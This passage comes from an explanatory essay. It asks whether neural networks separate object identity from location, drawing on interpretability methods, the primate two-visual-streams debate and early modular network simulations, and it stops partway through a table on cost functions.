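# Do neural networks separate "what" from "where", and does that help us interpret them?

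## What it means for a network to separate "what" from "where"

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label or a move in a game, through a long series of simple numerical steps. The numbers in those steps are set by training rather than by a programmer, so the people who build networks often cannot say how they work. Some researchers hope to find parts inside networks that match categories people already use. "What" and "where" are a well-known pair of such categories from brain science. Researchers often divide primate vision into a ventral stream, for what an object is, and a dorsal stream, for where it is or how to act on it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes, however, that both streams carry both kinds of information.

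Identity information, the "what", tells us which object or kind of object is present, regardless of its position, while location information, the "where", tells us an object's position, regardless of what it is. A network that kept the two apart would be easier to interpret. For example, if a game-playing program kept steering into a wall, an engineer could inspect only the part that holds locations.

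But researchers may be reading this match into the network. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn that researchers want to see human-like structure in networks and are poor judges of whether they have found it. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single element of an OpenAI language model that its discoverers named because its activity tracked positive and negative sentiment fairly well on a standard test set. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in systematic ways. Theirs is a position paper that assumes a gap between human and machine concepts. Still, "what" and "where" are easier to check than sentiment, because an experimenter can vary an object's shape and position independently, for example by moving a square across a screen or replacing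 it with a circle in the same place.

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a network uses stored weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer, then passes the results on. A unit is one slot in a layer, roughly comparable to a neuron, and its activation is the number it holds for a given input. In many image networks, the units form grids called channels. All the units in a channel detect the same pattern, each at its own place in the image, so a channel for vertical edges responds to them wherever they occur. This layout partly separates "what" from "where" for edges and textures, since the channel gives the pattern and the grid cell gives the place, but it doesn't determine how later layers handle whole objects.

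Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a score called the training objective, such as the share of images the network labels correctly. An agent is a system that chooses actions, which affect the input it receives next.

Attention lets a network select from what it has stored. The network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at each place in the input. Each place also has a third list, called a value. The result is a weighted average of the values, with more weight given to places whose keys better match the query.

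### Where a separation can sit

The most visible kind of separation is a pair of branches, which are chains of layers that run side by side and join only near the output. A wiring diagram shows the branches but not what each one does.

Within a single layer, some units could respond to an object's shape wherever it appears, while others respond to its position whatever its shape. An experimenter would find this by recording from one unit at a time.

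The same experimenter could also miss a real separation. Suppose one unit's activation is *shape + position* and another's is *shape − position*, where each word stands for a number. Each unit depends on both variables, but their sum depends only on shape and their difference only on position. If one plots the two activations against each other, shape and position vary along perpendicular directions. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) counts a representation as factorized whether separate groups of neurons or separate directions carry the two variables. There is a reason to expect directions in some parts of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a concept lines up naturally with a single unit only where some operation acts on each unit individually, and parts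 of many modern networks have no such operation.

Finally, a network might store "what" and "where" thoroughly mixed and separate them only when it uses the information, through its queries. One query could match on content (anything that looks like a key) and another on location (anything near the top left), with both reading from the same mixed information.

Separating "what" from "where", in the sense that matters here, requires a network to keep both kinds of information. A network that labels dogs may instead lose the location, so that its final layer is the same wherever the dog stands. Lindsey and Issa call that invariance.

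### Who put it there

A separation is built in when the designer imposes it, through the inputs, pretrained parts, training objectives that assign one part to naming and another to locating, or channels reserved for one kind of information. For example, in *ReGraph* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the dorsal branch of a video network receives twelve grey frames per clip, each cut into 196 coarse patches, while the ventral branch receives three colour frames, each cut into 784 fine patches. The dorsal branch starts from components pretrained on depth, motion and visual salience, and the ventral branch from components pretrained on objects. Attention then links the two, with queries from the ventral branch and keys and values from the dorsal. Given this design, it would not be surprising if the dorsal branch were good at motion. Kang and colleagues also claim that spatial patterns resembling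 those of the brain's grid cells emerged in the later dorsal layers, where the two branches have largely the same design. That claim may be right, but the patterns would still have emerged in a network whose division of labour was built in.

A branch-induced separation arises when a network has parallel branches with no assigned roles. Both branches might receive the same image and feed the same output, yet after training one might encode more information about location than the other. This would suggest that training tends to divide the work between branches when a network has them, but it would not show whether a network with a single path would develop a similar separation.

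A network can also learn to separate "what" from "where" without having branches or channels reserved for each. This is the kind of separation that matters for ordinary networks, which weren't designed with the two streams in mind. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) reports a possible example in DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. The researchers showed it pictures of simple shapes in varied positions, sizes and colours. Changing the shape shifted the activations in a nearly constant direction, changing its vertical position shifted them in another, and the two directions were close to perpendicular.

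### Three shapes in four positions

Suppose a network must represent a single shape (a circle, a square or a triangle) in one of four positions in a row. There are twelve possible scenes.

Suppose a network represents scenes that each contain one of three shapes in one of four positions. A conjunctive code has a unit for each combination, such as a circle in position 1, so it needs 3 × 4 = 12 units. A factored code has separate units (or directions) for identity and location. It needs three units for the shapes and four for the positions, or 7 in total, and each scene activates one of each. With a hundred shapes and a hundred positions, the conjunctive code needs 10,000 units and the factored code needs 200. The factored code also extends to new cases more easily, because whatever the rest of the network has learned to do with the triangle unit in positions 1 to 3 applies unchanged in position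 4.

The factored code also has a drawback. When it represents two objects, it doesn't record which shape is in which position. For example, a circle in position 1 and a triangle in position 4 activate the units *circle*, *triangle*, *1* and *4*, and the same four units are active if the objects swap places. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) analyzes this ambiguity in brain cells that respond to the value and position of an offer. In its theory, adding a conjunctive part to the response can remove the ambiguity while keeping the benefits of a factored code.

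Factored codes can also be more vulnerable to noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes by how far apart they place the two most similar stimuli for a given amount of activity, measured as the sum of squared activations. In the example, changing the shape switches one unit off and another on in either code, which gives a squared distance of 2. Each scene has an activity of 2 in the factored code, which uses two active units, and 1 in the conjunctive code, which uses one. For equal activity, the conjunctive code therefore separates its closest neighbours by twice the squared distance. This makes errors from noise less likely, so mixing "what" with "where" is not necessarily a flaw in a network.

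### Testing for interaction

The factored idea has an exact form. Write r(s,p) for the activation of a unit when shape s is in position p. The unit is additive if

r(s,p) = m + a_s + b_p

where m is the average over all scenes, a_s is a fixed amount for the shape, and b_p is a fixed amount for the position, with the shape amounts and the position amounts each averaging to zero. Here is a unit of that kind.

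| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Shape mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Square | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Triangle | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Position mean | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Replacing the circle with the triangle adds 4 in every position. An interaction is present when that is no longer so, when the effect of changing the shape depends on the position. The test for it takes each cell, subtracts the shape mean, subtracts the position mean, and adds back the grand mean, since the two subtractions have removed it twice:

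interaction(s,p) = r(s,p) − shape mean − position mean + grand mean

For an additive unit, this is (m + a_s + b_p) − (m + a_s) − (m + b_p) + m = 0. For the triangle in position 4, the table gives 9 − 7 − 7 + 5 = 0, and the result is also zero for the other eleven cells.

Now raise that one cell from 9 to 21, so that the unit has a special liking for triangles on the far right. The triangle mean rises to 10, the mean for position 4 to 11, and the grand mean to 6. The interactions are:

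| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Triangle | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

Changing one cell also moved the means, so every entry is now nonzero. It is safer to read the table as a whole, by squaring the entries and adding them up. Interaction then accounts for 72 of the 290 units of total variation (about 25%), shape for 36%, and position for 39%. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to words in language models. The word itself explains 19% to 38% of the variation in activity, its class (such as its part of speech) 1% to 3%, and the interaction between them 2% to 8%. The rest depends on the particular context.

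The first unit passed the test although it responds to both shape and position, so a zero shows that the two influences add together, not that the unit is devoted to one of them. The result also depends on the scale used to measure the unit's response. A unit that multiplies a shape number by a position number fails the test, but if both numbers are positive, it passes when we take the logarithm of its response.

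The arithmetic carries over to a whole layer if r, m, a_s and b_p become lists of numbers, one per unit. Each a_s is then a shift in the shared space. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits the activity of language models in this way, into a part for the place in the text, a part for the passage, and a remainder. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the place and passage parts were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05 (0 is a right angle). In Llama 2 the figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the text. GPT-2 also receives a separate signal for position at its input, so its designers built in part of the separation before training.

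Uselis and colleagues measured how much of the relevant variation in image networks a sum of separate parts can capture, where a score of 1 is perfect. Trained networks scored 0.4 to 0.6, and a random baseline scored 0.12 to 0.42. The networks are therefore partly additive, and some of that additivity does not come from training.

### Reading information out and showing that it matters

A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict an object's position from a layer's activations, the layer contains location information, but it isn't necessarily a "where" layer.

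A probe can succeed on either kind of code. In the twelve-unit conjunctive code, adding up the four triangle units gives a perfect triangle detector. The network also may never use what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers don't use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activity while the model itself gave a wrong one. A powerful enough probe can even succeed by learning the task itself. The usual check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

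In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations or weights and measures the effect on behaviour. The researcher can silence some units, which is called a lesion or ablation. Another option is to run an agent with its target on the left, copy in the supposed location activity from a run with the target on the right, and see which way the agent moves. If it moves right, the copied activity matters for steering. *Learning What and Where* (2022) reports an intervention on a network with built-in codes for the position and form of each object. Altering the position code moved handwritten digits around the image without changing their shapes, as expected from the code's label.

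Interventions can also mislead, mostly when they don't change the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a network may behave the same after losing a piece of information because it holds a second copy or can reach the same answer another way.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produces the behaviour. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, someone might call a branch the "where" branch because a probe can decode positions from it, even though the agent uses something else to steer. Formal tests of faithfulness rely on interventions.

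Generality is the degree to which an explanation holds for other inputs, training runs, architectures and scales. Even a perfectly faithful account of one network may be true only of that network. Generality also depends on what counts as finding the same thing twice. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists several criteria, including doing the same job, sitting in the same place and appearing at the same stage of training. Components can match on one criterion but not another. Trott tracked attention components that focus on the preceding word or word fragment across repeated training runs of small language models. They appeared at about the same stage each time, but their place in the network varied a good deal more.

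## Lesions, patients and anatomy: the two visual streams in primates

The first evidence for two visual streams came from lesion studies, in which researchers removed part of an animal's brain and checked which tasks it could no longer do. Later evidence came from patients, nerve fibres and brain scans. Nearly all of this work supports some division of labour, but researchers still disagree about what the division is and how sharp it is.

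### Two tasks and two lesions

In the late 1960s several researchers proposed that animals have one visual system for finding things and another for recognising them. Schneider, for example, found that hamsters with damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, had trouble orienting, while hamsters with damage to the visual cortex, part of the brain's folded outer layer, had trouble recognising patterns. In 1982 the neuroscientists Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin kept this distinction but placed both systems in the cortex.

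Their case drew on two tasks described in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways* (Baker and Kravitz, 2024). In the landmark task, a monkey chooses between two covered food wells, and the food is in the well closer to a nearby object. In the object discrimination task, the monkey chooses between two objects that look different, only one of which is ever rewarded. Pohl reported in 1973 that monkeys with parietal lesions did badly on the landmark task but not on object discrimination. Monkeys with temporal lesions showed the opposite pattern.

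Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation. Together, the results rule out the possibility that the landmark task is just harder, and so the first to suffer from any brain damage. If we knew only that parietal lesions impaired the landmark task and nothing else, difficulty could explain it. But monkeys with temporal lesions could do the landmark task and failed the other one.

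The result doesn't settle what the parietal cortex contributes, because the landmark task differs from object discrimination in more than its use of location. Its cue is also separate from the reward, and two experiments from around 1960 had already found that monkeys with parietal lesions struggle when the two are apart. The psychologists Milner and Goodale (1998) offer another explanation in *The Visual Brain in Action*, that the monkey fails to turn towards the landmark. If so, the lesion damages the control of looking, and the monkey's understanding of spatial relations may be intact.

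Ungerleider and Mishkin also wanted to show that each region sits at the end of a pathway from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where most visual information enters the cortex. Each half of the brain has its own V1, parietal cortex and temporal cortex, and a thick bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum joins the two halves. For the parietal cortex, the experiment goes like this:

1. Remove V1 on the left. The left parietal cortex is intact but no longer gets input from V1 on its own side.
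2. Remove the parietal cortex on the right. The right V1 is intact but has lost its parietal target on that side.
3. Visual information can now reach a working parietal cortex from a working V1 only by crossing the callosum, from right to left.
4. Cut the callosum.

If the monkey gets worse after the last step, it must have relied on the connection between the two surviving regions, since that step damaged neither of them. The same procedure works for the temporal cortex. The procedure shows that a route exists, but not how many areas it passes through or what else feeds into it.

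These experiments also showed that the two streams start from somewhat different inputs. The ventral stream relies on central vision, while the dorsal stream relies equally on central and peripheral vision. Ungerleider and Haxby (1994), in *'What' and 'where' in the human brain*, add that the dorsal stream gets its input mainly from the magnocellular layers of the relay between eye and cortex, while the ventral stream draws on both the magnocellular and the parvocellular layers. The streams therefore differ partly because of their wiring, like network branches designed to receive different kinds of input, rather than identical branches that receive the same image and later diverge.

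### Tracing the fibres and scanning people

Anatomists can check for separate pathways without giving an animal a task to perform. They inject a dye that travels backwards along nerve fibres and marks the cells that send signals to the injected spot. In *Organization of visual inputs to the inferior temporal and posterior parietal cortex*, Baizer, Ungerleider and Desimone (1991) injected different dyes into these two regions in macaques to compare where their inputs come from. Morel and Bullier used the same approach and found largely separate routes, with some shared sources. Young (1992) analysed a published list of which visual areas connect to which. The list had no information about where the areas lie in the brain, but they still fell into a dorsal and a ventral group.

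In humans, the evidence came first from patients and then from brain scans. *Functional segregation of color and motion processing in the human visual cortex* compares two patients. E.W., whose damage was in the temporal pathway, could not recognise faces or see colour normally but had normal depth and motion perception. A.F., whose damage was in the parietal pathway, had trouble locating things and seeing depth and some kinds of motion, but recognised faces normally. A.F. also recognised objects normally from ordinary angles but poorly from unusual ones, so the parietal damage had affected recognition too.

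Ungerleider and Haxby describe brain scans that measured blood flow while healthy people matched either faces or locations. In some conditions, the small squares in the location task contained faces, so the researchers could use the same pictures for both tasks and change only the instructions. Matching faces raised activity in the lower part of the brain, towards the temporal lobe, and matching locations raised it in the parietal lobe. Since the pictures were the same, the difference must have come from the task. Such scans can't show that a region is necessary for a task, which is why the lesion results mattered so much.

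### From "where" to "how"

By 1990 some findings no longer fitted the "where" label. Mountcastle and colleagues had found parietal neurons in monkeys that were active when the animal reached for a target, and others that were active when it moved its eyes to one. Ungerleider and Mishkin could reasonably count these as "where" neurons. But *One brain* (Goodale and Milner, 2006) describes another group that responded when the monkey grasped an object, wherever it was. A Japanese team led by Hideo Sakata then showed that many of these neurons were sensitive to the object's shape and size, even though shape was supposed to be processed in the "what" stream.

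At about the same time, Goodale and Milner were studying D.F., a patient who had suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not recognise objects by sight or tell simple shapes apart. In one test, she faced a slot that the experimenters could turn to different angles. When she tried to report the angle, in words or by turning a card in her hand to match, her answers bore little relation to the real one. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she did so accurately, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting point.

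D.F. did much the same with blocks. She could not show with her finger and thumb how wide a block was, but when she reached to pick it up, she opened her hand in proportion to its width well before touching it. If she looked at a block and then closed her eyes for two seconds before reaching, she no longer adjusted her grip to its size, whereas healthy people still did so after thirty seconds.

People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobe, seemed to have the opposite problem to D.F. Many could say where an object was and what it looked like, but they reached to the wrong place and failed to shape their hand to fit it. They did better when they had to wait before reaching. In one experiment, researchers showed patients an object, waited a few seconds and sometimes secretly swapped it for one of a different size. The patients opened their hands to fit the object they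 remembered, even though the new one was in plain view.

Goodale and Milner's *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992) drew on such evidence to propose that the ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream serves the control of movement, which changed "what" and "where" to "what" and "how". In *Two visual systems re-viewed* (2008), Milner and Goodale write that both streams process the structure and location of objects but use this information differently. To pick up a cup, the brain needs the cup's actual size and its position relative to the hand at that moment, because the person or the cup may move. To recognise the cup tomorrow from another chair, it is better to store the cup's size and position relative to other things in the scene.

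Ungerleider and Haxby disagreed, pointing out that the original theory had already given the parietal cortex a part in guiding reaches. They also argued that D.F. was weak evidence because her brain damage was diffuse. It was most apparent in areas that feed both the parietal and the temporal cortex, so nobody could be sure which regions were guiding her hand. They cited a review of 67 patients with parietal damage, who had trouble judging lengths, distances, orientations and positions. Problems with movement could not explain these errors, so the parietal cortex seemed to matter for perceiving space as well as for acting in it.

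Goodale and Milner later answered the point about D.F.'s brain. Scans showed severe damage to the area of her ventral stream that normally responds to objects, and what remained of the stream responded no more to line drawings than to scrambled versions of them. When she grasped objects, the front of her dorsal stream was active, as it is in healthy people. These findings make it much more plausible that the dorsal stream was guiding her hand, but they don't explain the 67 patients.

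### Whether illusions fool the hand

If perception and action use separate measurements of size, a healthy person might misjudge how big an object looks but still open their hand by the right amount to grasp it. In 1995 Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale tested this with the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than the same disc surrounded by large ones. They put two such figures side by side, each with a real disc in the middle that people could pick up. Participants took the disc on one side if the two looked equal in size and the disc on the other side if they looked different, so each choice showed what the person saw. Their choices followed the illusion, but the gap between finger and thumb as they reached depended mostly on the disc's real size.

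Volker Franz and others objected that the comparison was unfair. People judged the two discs against each other but grasped only one, and direct comparison makes the illusion about 50% larger than the sum of two separate comparisons with a neutral disc. Some later experiments asked people to show a disc's apparent size with finger and thumb, which raises a problem of scale. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, note that in one such experiment this manual estimate grew by about 1.6 mm for every 1 mm of real size, whereas the grip in grasping grows by only about 0.82 mm. Suppose an illusion makes a disc look exactly 1 mm larger. The estimate will shift by 1.6 mm and the grip by 0.82 mm, and the illusion will seem to affect perception twice as much as action even if both rely on a single measurement. Dividing each shift by its own slope removes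 the discrepancy:

1.6 / 1.6 = 0.82 / 0.82 = 1 mm

Goodale's side replied that when the grip did change, the illusion might not be the cause. In the usual display, fingers fit between the disc and the large circles, but the small circles are too close to the disc for that. People might therefore open their hands wider to reach around the whole figure when the circles are small, as if the circles were obstacles. To separate the two explanations, Kopiske and colleagues added figures with large circles near the disc and small circles far from it. The grip should be wider for near circles if people were avoiding obstacles, and wider for small circles if the illusion was at work.

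Four laboratories tested 144 people using a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. People opened their grip wider with the small, distant circles, as the illusion predicts. After correction for slope, the illusion affected grasping about as much as perception. This makes it hard to argue that grasping is unaffected by this illusion when the figures are shown one at a time.

The dispute continued with *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023), which returned to two side-by-side figures and tested 24 students. The discs had to differ by 2.6 mm on average to look the same size. Manual estimates followed the discs' apparent sizes, while grips followed their real sizes, even after the correction for slope. Whitwell and colleagues also tracked the participants' eyes, in case people escape the illusion while grasping by looking only at their target,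 but found no difference in gaze that could explain the result. Participants both estimated and grasped a single chosen disc in the same display, so Franz's complaint about mismatched tasks has less force here than it had for the 1995 study. But the sample was a sixth the size of the one in the four-laboratory study, and the two results remain hard to reconcile.

Tzvi Ganel, Goodale and others have used a stricter test with a different illusion. They placed two objects of different sizes on a background that makes the larger one look like the smaller one. Perception and action should then differ in direction as well as in amount, which a difference in scale could not explain. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* (2020) describes such experiments, in which people misjudged which object was larger but opened their fingers according to the real sizes. *Accurate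 Visuomotor Control below the Perceptual Threshold of Size Discrimination* (2012) reports a similar result without an illusion, using size differences so small that people often misjudged them.

Another line of evidence for two separate streams has weakened. Perception of size follows Weber's law, meaning the smallest difference people can detect grows in proportion to the object's size. Many studies claimed that grasping does not follow this law. *Modal and amodal cognition* (2023) cites a re-evaluation by Bhatia and colleagues, who argue that it does once the analyses are corrected.

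Milner and Goodale have become more specific about when an illusion should leave actions unaffected. Some illusions arise in early visual areas, before the two streams separate, and should affect both judgement and action. Dyde and Milner's results with two illusions of tilt fit this prediction. The one that probably arises early affected judgement and action equally, while the one that probably arises late affected only judgement. Awkward movements are another exception. When people grasped with the thumb and ring finger, an illusion affected their grasp at first, but not after three days of practice. By 2008, Milner and Goodale expected an action to be likely to escape an illusion only if the illusion arose late and the action was well practised, right-handed and made immediately towards a visible target. Several of these conditions have their own experimental support, but having so many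 makes the theory difficult to refute, because a critic's result can usually be attributed to one of the exceptions.

Even a clear difference between perceptual judgements and hand movements would not establish that perception and action use separate pathways. *The Two-Wrongs model explains perception-action dissociations for illusions* (2015) shows how one class of illusions can produce such a difference without them. In November 2024, *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* described the behavioural evidence as still controversial.

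### Testing D.F. again

Thomas Schenk argued in 2006 that D.F.'s problem was not with perception as such. In his experiment she had to deal with the position of a dot in four ways:

| | Position relative to another object | Position relative to her own body |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging** | Say which of two dots is closer to a mark: poor | Say which of two dots is closer to her finger: better |
| **Moving** | Reproduce the distance between mark and dot by moving her finger elsewhere: poor | Point at the dot: as good as controls |

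If D.F. had lost perception and kept action, her results should have differed between the rows. Schenk instead found that they differed between the columns, and concluded that D.F. had lost the ability to relate objects to one another.

Milner and Goodale dispute two of the four cells. They suggest that D.F. did better at judging distances from her finger because she could imagine pointing at each dot. She used a similar strategy in another study, where she could copy the angle of a line only if she first traced it in the air or had time to imagine doing so. They regard reproducing a distance elsewhere as a report made with the hand, since the movement isn't aimed at the thing she sees. Both replies are reasonable, and together they restore the original theory. They also mean that we can't tell from the form of a task whether it tests perception or action. We need to know how the person solved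 it, which is usually what the experiment was meant to find out.

In 2012, Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath reassessed D.F.'s abilities with stricter statistics and found less contrast between her perception and her actions than had first appeared. In the same year, Hesse, Ball and Schenk found that she reached and grasped abnormally when objects were away from the centre of her gaze. Patients with optic ataxia also often reach normally for things they look at directly but make errors in peripheral vision. Part of the apparent opposition between D.F.'s deficits and theirs may therefore have come from testing her in central vision and them in peripheral vision.

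Goodale, Milner and their collaborators continue to defend their reading of D.F.'s case. Kopiske and colleagues reviewed the exchange and thought that studies of patients might not settle the question, which was one reason they ran their large study of healthy people. In a review of the whole model, Schenk and McIntosh concluded that it was right in spirit but that its supporters had overstated how independent the streams are. They recommended treating the model as a set of heuristics for guiding research rather than as a formal hypothesis.

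### Shape in one stream, position in the other

Recordings and scans also show that each stream carries information once thought to belong only to the other. For example, the grasping neurons that Sakata's team studied in the parietal cortex carry information about shape. When another group temporarily silenced a small part of a monkey's parietal cortex with a drug, the animal could no longer shape its hand properly to pick things up. Baker and Kravitz also cite scans in which the human parietal cortex responds to shape when no grasping is involved, so hand control can't fully explain why the region responds to shape.

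The ventral stream carries information about an object's position, which is more surprising because researchers long described that stream as discarding position in order to recognise an object anywhere. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (2016), Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo recorded from macaques viewing objects in varied positions, sizes and poses against unrelated natural backgrounds. Simple decoders, similar to the probes used on networks, could read an object's position better from the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the stream, than from V4, in the middle.

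An object's position becomes easier to decode between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, even though each V1 cell responds to a small patch of the scene. V1 cells give the position of every edge, including those in the background, so locating a car requires working out which edges belong to it. A simple decoder can't do that from early activity, but by the inferior temporal cortex the brain has already done much of this. Identity and location may therefore emerge together from the same processing.

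This is consistent with the older finding that some temporal cells keep their preferences across changes of view and size. A cell can prefer faces to houses at every position and still respond more strongly to stimuli on the left than on the right. Such a cell could be additive in the sense defined earlier. The decoder's success shows that a probe for location would succeed in the brain's "what" stream, but, as with any probe, it doesn't show that the monkey uses the information.

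The streams can also exchange information. In 1994 Ungerleider and Haxby described limited cross-talk between them, but thirty years later Baker and Kravitz list a good deal of it. In humans, a major fibre bundle called the vertical occipital fasciculus connects the parietal cortex with the underside of the brain, where the ventral stream lies. In monkeys, some areas of the two streams connect directly, and one of the dorsal stream's three main outputs leads to the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory and navigation.

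The motion area MT is especially hard to place. Diagrams usually put it in the dorsal stream, but it connects to both streams, and Young's analysis grouped it with the early visual areas. Motion is also useful for both purposes, since it helps people catch a ball and can be enough to identify a friend by their walk. In 2021 David Pitcher and Ungerleider herself proposed a third visual pathway, specialised for perceiving other people, that runs from V1 through MT and along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. Other researchers have proposed different third pathways, mostly based on human brain scans, and some have argued for several dorsal and several ventral pathways.

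Baker and Kravitz doubt that scans alone will reveal the correct number of visual streams. They think the activity of these regions adapts to what the animal is trying to do, so any measurement of function partly reflects the situation at the time, even when the subject is resting in a scanner. They would rather start from anatomy, which is more stable, but the best methods for tracing fibres are used in animals, and knowledge of human wiring is still poor.

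### Two interconnected networks

In the early 2010s, Baker and Kravitz updated the account of the two pathways with Ungerleider and Mishkin, who had originally proposed it. They mainly argue against the textbook picture, in which the pathways leave V1 and never meet. They also reject the idea that each area in a pathway finishes its step and then passes the result to the next.

V1 sends signals to V2, the next area along, but also directly to V3, V4, MT and V6. Most connections are matched by one running the other way. In 1991 Felleman and Van Essen, whose diagram became the standard picture of the visual hierarchy, thought these facts ruled out strictly serial processing.

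Lesions within the ventral stream support the same conclusion. Monkeys have trouble recognising things after losing TE, the last major area in the stream, but not after losing TEO, the area just before it. If everything passed through TEO on its way to TE, losing either area should be about equally harmful. When monkeys sort pictures into categories, removing TEO causes a milder deficit than removing TE, and removing both causes a deficit roughly equal to the sum of the two, as expected if the areas work partly in parallel.

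The streams also end in more than one place. Baker and Kravitz count six major outputs from the ventral stream, which leave from many points along its length and go to regions involved in memory, emotion, reward and habit, among others. So the brain has no final area that assembles one finished description of an object for everything else to use. They call each stream a recurrent heterarchy, meaning that signals run back as well as forward and that no area necessarily ranks above another.

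They still accept the division into two streams. Connections are denser within each stream than between them, so areas in the same stream influence one another more and tend to have related functions. The division is therefore useful on a large scale, such as for predicting the effects of a stroke, but less useful for working out what a particular area does. They also keep what they regard as the core insight of 1982, that a region's connections shape what it does.

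### A rough template for networks

Anyone looking for the two streams in an artificial network first has to decide which theory to test. In Ungerleider and Mishkin's theory, the streams differ in the information they carry, so if a probe finds plenty of location information in a network's supposed "what" branch, that counts against a strict version of the theory. The same result is consistent with Goodale and Milner's theory, in which both streams carry location information but use it differently. Testing their theory requires a system that both recognises things and acts on them, so agents are better suited to it than programs that only label photographs.

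A perfectly clean split would also be poor evidence that a network resembles the brain, because a monkey's visual system does not keep all its location information in one stream. A partial split is closer to the biology, but almost any network with two branches has one, including some untrained networks. Matching the result of Pohl's experiment is a stricter test. Silencing one branch must impair one task and spare the other, and silencing the second branch must do the reverse.

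Baker and Kravitz can justify speaking of two streams because the connections are denser within each stream than between them. A neural network without separate branches, where each layer feeds the next, may have no such grouping in its wiring. The case for two streams then has to rest on how the units respond and the effects of altering them, and the conclusion could change with the task.

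## Theory and small simulations: when separation should pay

A network built without separate branches should learn to separate identity from location only if doing so speeds up learning or reduces whatever penalty the designer has placed on running the network. Researchers began looking for such a benefit in the late 1980s, using networks of a few dozen units, and have since turned to mathematical proofs.

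### A divided hidden layer

In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (1989), Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn asked whether two streams might be more efficient than one. Their network's input was a 5 × 5 grid of cells, each on or off. Each of the nine shapes was a pattern of five lit cells in a 3 × 3 block, and the block could sit in nine positions on the grid, giving 81 images. The network had nine output units for shape and nine for position, and a correct answer switched on one of each. A single hidden layer of 18 units connected the input to the output.

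In the undivided version, every hidden unit fed every output. In the split version, some hidden units fed only the shape outputs and the others fed only the position outputs. The experiment measured whether this built-in separation helped.

Separating "what" from "where" should help because it reduces interference between the two tasks during training. Each output's error produces a correction to the weights of the hidden units that feed it. Suppose the errors in the shape outputs would raise one of a shared unit's weights by 0.3, while the errors in the position outputs would lower it by 0.2. The net correction is +0.1, which is too small for the shape task and in the wrong direction for the position task. If the unit served only one task, its weights would receive only that task's correction.

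Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting improved performance only when both groups of hidden units were large enough for their tasks. When they were, the split networks formed more efficient internal representations. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) report in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* that a network split in the right proportion learned much more efficiently than an undivided one. The measure was the error left after a fixed amount of training, so the result concerns how easily a network learns the tasks, and an undivided network might catch up with more training.

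### Networks that compete

Rueckl and colleagues divided the hidden units by hand. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and Barto tried to get the division from training instead, using the same shapes and positions. Their system contained several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that decided how much each expert contributed. With two experts, the usual gating rule is

output = g₁ · y₁ + g₂ · y₂, where g₁ + g₂ = 1

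Here y₁ and y₂ are the experts' answers, and g₁ and g₂ are the shares that the gating network gives them for the current input. Training raises the share of whichever expert has the smaller error. The expert with the larger share also receives more of the correction, so it improves faster on similar cases. A small early advantage in locating shapes can therefore grow until one expert handles all the location cases. Jacobs and Jordan describe this outcome in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* as different networks learning different training patterns.

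The system learned to handle the two tasks in separate experts. This is close to a branch-induced separation, since no expert was assigned a task, but the competition itself rewards specialists. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, points out that it is difficult to set up such a system without favouring separate modules from the start.

### The cost function decides

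Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, also avoided choosing the architecture by hand, but did so by letting it evolve. Each simulation had a population of 200 networks that learned the task of Rueckl and colleagues. Each network inherited its learning rates and two numbers that set how many hidden units served shape, position or both. Networks that learned well tended to survive and have offspring, which inherited these values with small random changes.

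The result depended on the cost function, the formula that combines a network's errors into the number that training tries to reduce. Rueckl and colleagues had used squared error. The alternative was cross-entropy, a standard choice for problems where the answer is one of several categories.

| Hidden units | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Split between the tasks | Shared by both tasks |
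| 36 | Varied from run to run | Shared by both tasks |

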